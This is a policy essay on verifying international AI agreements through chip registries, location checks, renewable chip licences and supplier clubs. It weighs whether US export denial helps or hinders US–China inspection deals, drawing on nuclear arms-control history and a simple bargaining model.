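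A chip registry is verification only if the constrained state helps run it. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry of chip locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one in which owners report their chips to "a central regulator". If that regulator were the US Commerce Department, the registry would help enforce denial. The same would be true if the United States and its allies ran it to keep chips from China, because China would have no part in running it.

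### Sorting by access and technology

Wasil and colleagues instead sort ten methods by the cooperation each needs. The five *national technical means*, such as satellites and customs data, need little or no help from the suspected country. The three *access-dependent* methods (inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers) need that country's approval. The two *hardware-dependent* methods (location tracking and automatic reporting by chips) need an agreement that includes the major chip-making countries.

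This classification is useful to a government that wants to know what it could do now and whose cooperation it would need. It does not distinguish methods used for denial from those used to verify an agreement, and each category has examples of both.

| Category | Serving denial | Serving an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite searches for data centres with smuggled chips | Satellite counts of missile silos under the 1972 agreements |
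| Access-dependent | American end-use visits in China | New START inspections |
| Hardware-dependent | Location checks under American export law | Location checks that the United States and China ran together |

The hardware category causes the most confusion because the country that has to agree may not be the one under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues write that location tracking requires international agreement on how manufacturers build chips. But the Chip Security Act could require it by national law for American-designed chips. Even if Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands formally agreed to help, that would not mean China had consented.

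Some of the precedents Wasil and colleagues cite come from export control or commerce. They compare customs analysis with the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American arms before and after a sale. Their precedent for chips that report forbidden uses is Nvidia's Light Hash Rate graphics cards, which could detect that an owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia imposed that check on its own customers. These examples show that the methods can work, but not that a rival government would accept them.

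Classifications by technical task have the same limitation. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, preventing anyone from acquiring untracked chips, and finding hidden ones. It groups export controls with tracking chip production because both keep new chips with known owners, and deliberately leaves out legal and sovereignty problems. Ansari groups mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and finds that those a treaty most needs, such as meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature.

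Hardware checks will probably be used for export control first. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect checking claims about exported chips to be among the earliest uses. They explain that this is easier because other governments must trust a device that checks an international agreement, but not one that enforces a single country's export rules.

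### Chips with a licence that runs out

A renewable licence gives the seller's government power over a chip after the sale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a temporary password. A cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets another key. If each of the 10,000 chips in the invented data centre had a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the site could complete one training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations before it needed new licences.

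*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding this feature to existing chips by updating their built-in software. The chips would need to check that updates are genuine, block a return to older versions, and record used licences in secure memory. The paper estimates that suitable chips could support licensing within a year, and suggests that manufacturers might then be able to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

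The arrangement is still denial, though a buyer might welcome it. The seller's government could refuse to renew a licence even if the buyer had kept every promise, and it could let all the licences in a country expire during a diplomatic crisis. The buyer's government would have no say in these decisions unless a treaty gave it one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving governments or international bodies control of the same device as a "pause button" for AI development. If American and Chinese officials both had to approve each licence, each country could stop the other's chips. That would be reciprocal, but it would still enforce an agreement rather than verify one, because refusing a licence does not reveal what a chip has been doing.

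The rule for renewing a chip's licence matters as much as who applies it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules that bind every user from a discretionary power to shut down particular chips. Under a fixed rule, a licence might renew automatically whenever inspectors had confirmed the chip's workload log. The inspections would be the verification, and the need to renew the licence would give the owner a strong reason to allow them.

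### Belfield's agency and Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines inspection with a supplier club. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance, and help members share the benefits of AI. It would start with published documents and remote checks, and add data centre inspections last. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its standard inspection model. The agency's inspectors might examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

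The *Secure Chips Agreement* would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks the agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the supply chain. Chips go out of date quickly, so stockpiling them would not protect a country from the restrictions for long.

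It would develop in four steps. Chip companies would give each chip a unique identifier and report transfers to a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then check samples of chips, and manufacturers would add features such as location checks. Finally, members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

Suppose that the United Arab Emirates, a large importer of chips, joined both bodies. It would regulate its AI developers, admit the agency's auditors and keep its access to chips. The audits would be verification, because the Emirates would have agreed to be both constrained and checked. China would probably not be a member, since Belfield expects general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and American fears of espionage to produce an agency of US allies. The same count of chips in Abu Dhabi could therefore verify the Emirates'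 compliance and help deny chips to China.

Belfield argues that the agreement would be less antagonistic than the existing controls, which cut China off completely, because it would offer China a way to regain access. The difference is smaller than it was in 2024, since the United States now considers H200 sales to China case by case. China would therefore gain less from joining, unless membership also included access to faster chips.

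### How far the Non-Proliferation Treaty comparison holds

Belfield's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which members accept inspection and exporters restrict what they sell to countries that do not accept it. The comparison supports classing supplier clubs as part denial and part verification, but the NPT itself denies outsiders less than Belfield's summary implies. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or specialised equipment for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material is under IAEA safeguards. A country outside the treaty could therefore import a reactor and accept inspection of that reactor alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make inspection of all a country's nuclear material a general condition of new sales until 1992. In 2008 it exempted India, which had never joined the NPT.

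A chip agreement could copy the older, milder rule. A country that refused to join could still buy 10,000 chips if it let inspectors monitor them. China would find this easier to accept than full membership, but inspectors would learn nothing about Chinese-made chips elsewhere.

Most countries have joined the NPT, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a few suppliers, and China, the country they most want to constrain, would remain outside. The NPT is a good precedent for inspecting the Emirates under the agreement, but it gives little reason to call refusing chips to China "verification".

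The NPT also lets only five of its members keep nuclear weapons. Belfield's scheme would be formally more equal because it would apply the same standards to American developers, but the countries that make the chips would have much more power than those that import them. Belfield accepts that critics might see an "unfair divide".

The draft superintelligence treaty builds a similar club around both the United States and China. Exporters could normally expect approval for chip sales to other parties and refusal for sales to outsiders. Both the United States and China would have to consent to any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses shared export controls, with an international authority issuing the licences, but identifies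 no easy way to stop a member from breaking them later.

### Converting an American location check

Suppose the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department chooses timed messages, and, as CSET recommends, an operator certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the servers. The United States and China could use the same kind of message to verify an agreement between them, but they would have to change almost everything else about the system. They would also need a commitment that the messages could verify, such as keeping all large groups of AI chips at declared sites.

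**Reciprocity.** Nvidia chips in Texas and Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia would both have to reply to location checks, whereas the version of the act offered in June 2026 exempts chips inside the United States. The checks would also have to be more precise. BIS mainly wants to know that a chip has not gone to China, so it is enough to place the chip within 1,000 km of Singapore. Checking that a chip is still at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, requires a much smaller radius. To place it within 30 km of a server, the reply would have to arrive within 0.2 milliseconds of the request, because light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways (300 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 30 km). Each country would therefore have to let the other put servers near its data centres, and the chips would have to sign their replies very quickly.

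Neither government would trust keys that the other's manufacturers controlled, so the two could run separate servers and supervise the creation of new keys together. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. For a location check, a mismatch should probably lead to an inquiry instead, because a lock would let either side disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

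Factory checks would also need joint supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one rigged device if 1,000 had been rigged.

Both governments would need every measurement, not just a list of suspicious chips, so that Chinese officials could repeat a failed American check from their own server. The draft superintelligence treaty has a suitable rule, which requires its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered.

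Limiting how each side can use the other's declarations may be the hardest change. A complete Chinese declaration would include any smuggled Nvidia chips, and American prosecutors could use it to investigate the suppliers. China would have a strong reason to leave those chips out unless the United States promised not to use the declaration for prosecutions or sanctions. An amnesty limited to chips already in China would avoid rewarding future smuggling, although Congress might still dislike it. The parties could also forbid the use of site locations for military planning, but neither could check that the other had obeyed.

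The proposals differ in how they handle disputes. BIS alone currently decides whether a company's explanation is good enough. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. A challenge inspection would then need the consent of both the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. New START is a better model for inspections because it gave each side a fixed number a year that the other could not veto.

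**Exit terms.** BIS can change its rules with little notice, and a company can escape them by giving up American chips. A treaty partner would need a notice period before withdrawal, during which the checks continued. The draft superintelligence treaty requires 12 months' notice and would require a departing state to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Neither country is likely to accept those terms for a location check. A shorter notice period and the removal of each side's servers would be more realistic.

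Converting only part of the system would have a more limited effect. If BIS just sent China its results, China could dispute mistakes but would still have no way to check American chips. If Malaysia hosted the servers and received the results, it and the United States could verify a Malaysian promise to keep the chips in Malaysia, but that promise would still help deny the chips to China.

### When consent comes under pressure

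Sceptics could object that denial and verification differ only in degree, because states also accept verification under pressure. On this view, denial is the same pressure applied to a state that has not yet given in. China admitted more American visitors after BIS threatened to restrict supplies to its companies. The Emirates would join a supplier club to get chips. Even the United States and China would probably sign a treaty partly out of fear of each other.

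The objection is right that consent comes in degrees. What a state loses by refusing also matters. A country that turns down a new benefit is no worse off than before, whereas one that refuses under threat of sanctions or bombing may lose something it already has. Access to chips fits neither case neatly, because Gulf states could import them much more freely before the United States tightened its controls in 2023. American officials might see an offer to restore that access as generous, while Emirati officials might see it as coercive.

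But pressure mainly affects the answer to one of the five questions. The Emirates might join the club reluctantly and still have the right to invoke a treaty, dispute findings and leave. China has none of these rights under the American chip controls, regardless of how much pressure it feels. These differences are also easier to establish than a government's motives, because they are written into a law or treaty.

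Pressure to join a treaty can also make a state's consent legally void. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against any state developing superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. It bases them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but governments and lawyers dispute how far that right extends before an attack. If a smaller country joined only because members had threatened to bomb its data centres, and the threat violated the Charter, the country's consent would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

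A country that joined under threat would also have fewer rights than the United States and China. The draft guarantees full access to the results only to those two, and it initially gives only them a veto. A country that left would have to give up its large groups of chips and could still face attack. The treaty would be cooperative verification for the United States and China, but closer to the compulsory inspections in Iraq for a country that joined under threat.

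## Whether denying chips helps or hinders an agreement on inspection

The United States and China would join an inspection agreement freely only if each expected to be better off with it than without it. American chip controls worsen China's position without an agreement, which might encourage it to negotiate. But they also give China more reason to keep inspectors out, and they may leave the United States less interested in limiting itself.

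### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Arms races are expensive, yet states seldom agree to limit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of the other side cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections. But inspections also reveal other information, so someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

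In a mathematical model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. The chance of detecting cheating has to be high enough to deter it, but the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building more weapons, than keep the agreement. For example, if deterring cheating takes a 70% chance of detection, and the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of access would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The results are similar when both states can arm.

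Coe and Vaynman support this with government records. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to verify any limits on armies and air forces. Britain resisted, partly because its stocks of war material had in some respects fallen to "a dangerously low level" and it did not want other countries to find out. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided the problem, since spies and newspapers could easily discover a battleship under construction. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower access. Coe and Vaynman also think that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly to protect Saddam Hussein from a coup.

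The arms races studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented. Because it is easy to call a trade-off "severe" after talks have failed, records from the time are better evidence, and the British ones are quite explicit.

### Which technologies are easier to limit

Vaynman has since worked with Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, on why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. For each of 24 military technologies, they examined how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. Deep integration makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who enters one factory may learn about many unrelated products and weapons.

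| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits checked by satellite | Warships in the 1920s: limits checked by intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: talks failed |

Between the 1960s and the late 1970s, satellites came into much wider use and space weapons became harder to identify. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise one carrying nuclear weapons. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons from orbit without requiring inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, armies and companies used satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed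 between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections risked disclosing sensitive information.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as anti-satellite weapons, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and AI will have uses almost everywhere. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is less pessimistic about the computing behind AI. He points out that a large cluster of chips is a visible industrial installation, but that it may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once. An agreement about chips therefore has better prospects than one about algorithms, though inspectors would still enter buildings full of unrelated secrets.

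### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The negotiators reduced the question of access to how many of these visits to allow.

For several years the standard American demand was 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the number came from the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet government offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send "NATO spies".

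In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again, apparently because of a misunderstanding. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four a year, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter was present at Dean's conversations with the Soviet deputy foreign minister. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering two or three. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

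The original American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have had roughly a 14% chance of finding at least one test, seven a 31% chance, and 20 a 68% chance. Visiting the most suspicious sites first would have improved these odds. Seismologists could not say whether 14% or 31% was enough. Daley describes the choice of either three or seven inspections as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

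The Soviet fear of spying had some basis. Burr and Montford report that President Eisenhower's government had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". A state that is behind may therefore have more to hide than one that is ahead, so a policy intended to keep China behind could make it less willing to accept inspections.

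In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It allowed underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required inspectors.

### A model of access and denial

The same bargaining problem would arise if the United States and China negotiated the agreement on declaring large training runs described earlier. China would accept a level of access if:

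value of mutual restraint − loss from disclosure > position without an agreement

The United States would apply the same test to itself and would also require a minimum chance of detecting a secret training run, say 75% within a year. The numbers below are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

| Access to Chinese data centres | Chance of detection | China's loss from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
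| Declarations and satellites | 30% | 1 |
| Inspectors count chips | 60% | 3 |
| Inspectors count chips and test workload records | 80% | 5 |
| Inspectors go anywhere at any time | 95% | 9 |

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to China and its position without an agreement is worth 6. China would accept inspection only if it lost less than 4 from it, so it would let inspectors count chips but not test workload records. A chip count gives the United States only a 60% chance of detecting a violation, which is too low for it to accept, so there is no agreement.

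Suppose that restraint is also worth 10 to the United States, and the position without an agreement is also worth 6. The United States would lose 3 by opening its data centres to tests of workload records. This is less than China's loss because a good deal about American sites is already public through permits and company statements. The next table shows how chip denial could affect an agreement with that level of access.

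| Situation | China with / without agreement | United States with / without agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 10 − 5 = 5 / 6 | 10 − 3 = 7 / 6 | China refuses |
| Denial weakens China | 5 / 4 | 7 / 6 | Both accept |
| Denial weakens China and raises its loss from disclosure | 10 − 8 = 2 / 4 | 7 / 6 | China refuses |
| Denial weakens China and increases the American lead | 5 / 4 | 7 / 8 | The United States refuses |

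In the argument for leverage (the second row), China has more to fear from an unrestricted race when it has fewer chips, so it accepts inspection access that it would otherwise have rejected.

In the third row, the controls also make the inspectors' findings more dangerous to China. A complete count would reveal any smuggled chips, where China was short of computing, and which domestic chips were replacing American ones. The United States could use this information to tighten its controls.

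The fourth row is about American motives. Daley argues that advance warning of large training runs appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that thinks it can win a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival. If chip controls worked well enough to make a lasting American advantage seem likely, the United States might no longer want the agreement that the controls were supposed to bring about.

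The United States could make the agreement in the third row acceptable to China by offering to relax the controls. If the extra chips were worth 3 to China, it would have 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 with an agreement and 4 without one. But the United States would gain only 1 from the original agreement, so it would make the offer only if its loss from the extra sales were less than 1. A promise not to use inspection data for export enforcement might involve a smaller loss. If China believed the promise, its loss from disclosure could fall back to 5.

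### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make these bargains harder, because software that finds more violations in a data centre's records can also find more secrets in them. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and electricity use, it might show when a new model was due. The host would also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from records that its rival had stored.

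In the model, too, better monitoring at every level can end an agreement. In the second row, both countries accept tests of workload records. New analysis software raises the chance of detection from those records from 80% to 90%, but it also raises China's loss from 5 to 7. China now gets 3 from an agreement and 4 without one, so it refuses the tests and offers a chip count instead. The software also raises the chance of detection from a chip count, from 60% to 70%, but the United States still wants 75%, so the countries reach no agreement.

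With slightly different numbers, the software would help. If it had raised detection from a chip count to 75% while raising China's loss to only 4, both sides could have settled on a less intrusive inspection than before. Coe and Vaynman list better sensors among the developments that should make arms control easier, and credit satellites with making the 1972 missile agreement possible. Satellites observe from outside and need no access, whereas Daley mostly writes about data that the host has to hand over. The effect of a new method therefore depends on whether it replaces access or extracts more information from it.

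Domestic politics can make the problem worse. Opponents of a nuclear test ban emphasised that tests could be muffled in underground cavities, although whether this was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement cannot be verified. Negotiators would then ask for more access to satisfy them, which would increase the other side's fear of spying.

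Daley's main remedy is to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Network taps that release only a hash are one attempt to do this. Daley says we can only guess whether such methods can withstand a determined state. They also could not control what an intelligence agency inferred from other sources.

### Supply as an incentive to accept inspection

Exporters have persuaded countries to accept inspection before, notably through the nuclear supply rule in Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's case shows the strength and limits of this incentive. Because India was outside the treaty, it had great difficulty buying reactors and fuel for decades. When suppliers exempted it in 2008, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards but kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors.

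The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading with non-members in the chemicals on its second list, many of which have some industrial uses. To export the more common chemicals on its third list to non-members, members need a certificate of their intended use. The American chemical industry supported ratification in 1997 partly because it estimated that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in sales. Egypt, Israel and North Korea did not ratify the convention despite these restrictions, probably because security mattered more to them than the trade.

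The United States could make a similar offer with chips. It already attaches conditions to H200 sales, and it could sell faster chips to Chinese data centres that accept joint inspection. The end-use visits that resumed in China in 2022, under the threat of lost supplies, are a small precedent.

These examples suggest that countries can gain access to civilian sites by offering supplies to operators who want foreign goods. They are weaker evidence that such offers can get a rival to open its military sites or limit its most important technology. A Chinese cloud company might admit inspectors in return for 10,000 American chips. The Chinese army would have less reason to do so, especially if it used Chinese chips.

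Denial might also help by limiting how many countries have to negotiate. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) concludes from past agreements that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to take part. If chip controls left only the United States and China able to train the most capable models, two governments could settle most of the terms. But Lamberth and Scharre also find that states resist limits on weapons with high military value, and treating AI chips as a strategic prize is unlikely to make either government see AI as less important.

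### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. The United States had agreed earlier that month to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

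Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later it published a longer statement opposing backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion. In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The regulator may have been worried, or may have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, or both. Either way, it could cite American proposals to track chips as a reason to distrust American hardware, even though the Chip Security Act was only two months old and had not become law. Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence software shows that locating chips was technically feasible, but customers install it openly, so it is not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

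This dispute is good evidence that export enforcement can make verification tools harder to share. If American officials used location checks to enforce a ban on sales to China, a Chinese negotiator would be reluctant to accept the same checks as a neutral way to verify an agreement. Recorders that each country builds for itself would avoid part of the problem, but the two countries would first have to agree to install them.

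### Chinese chips and the value of access

The offer of American chips also loses value if China can make its own. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200. He attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chip industry and thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

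Bessent had a political reason to describe the American lead as large, but other evidence also suggests that Chinese production is limited. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders cannot check such estimates precisely. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits because the Netherlands does not license their export to China. Still, Huawei's Horinger site shows that Chinese suppliers can fill a very large data centre.

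Low demand for the H200 therefore does not by itself prove that China no longer needs American chips. Chinese buyers may dislike the terms of sale, including having to disclose their customers. Officials may also accept worse chips now to avoid depending on a rival later. In the model, replacing American chips with domestic ones would gradually raise China's position without an agreement from 4 back towards 6, weakening any leverage from denial.

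Chinese chip production would also make verification harder. The United States does not have sales records from China's domestic factories, so as more of China's chips came from them, inspectors would need access to the factories to keep the same chance of detection. By encouraging domestic production, American controls would then have increased both the access the United States needed and China's reasons to refuse it.

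*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues against relying on chips because smuggling weakens the controls and better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. Its examples include DeepSeek's competitive models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023. Those cases show that China continued to advance under the controls, but not how much faster it would have advanced with unlimited American chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies. It prefers a wider set of controls coordinated with allies, which would deny China more technology without giving it a reason to accept inspection.

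### The US–China talks of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese officials in New York to discuss AI and trade. The Americans presented their plan for AI incident notifications. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that these controls were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

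China's interest suggests that it would still value looser controls, despite the weak demand for H200s. Chinese officials may care more about faster chips, or about the equipment to make their own. By leaving the subject out, however, the United States gave up the chance to trade access to chips for access to data centres. Its restrictions may have put pressure on China, but China could not get them lifted by accepting inspectors.

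The controls did not prevent more modest cooperation. After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and improve communication between their armed forces. They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Each government chooses what to report through such a channel, so it largely avoids the disclosure problem.

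Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new limits on remote access to chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results in farm trade could build trust.

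Bessent described the main AI result as an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an inspector would have to know what happened inside a command centre. Vaynman and Volpe had suggested that governments might find it easier to agree on how they use AI than on which systems they may have. They also warned that other states could discover a violation of such a rule only after the damage was done.

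These meetings are only a limited test of whether denial helps or hinders an agreement on inspection, because neither government is known to have proposed inspecting the other's data centres. They are evidence that chip controls do not make all cooperation on AI impossible, but not that the controls are bringing China closer to accepting inspectors. To test that, the United States would have to offer specific chips in return for specific inspections, and say what it would do with the information. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
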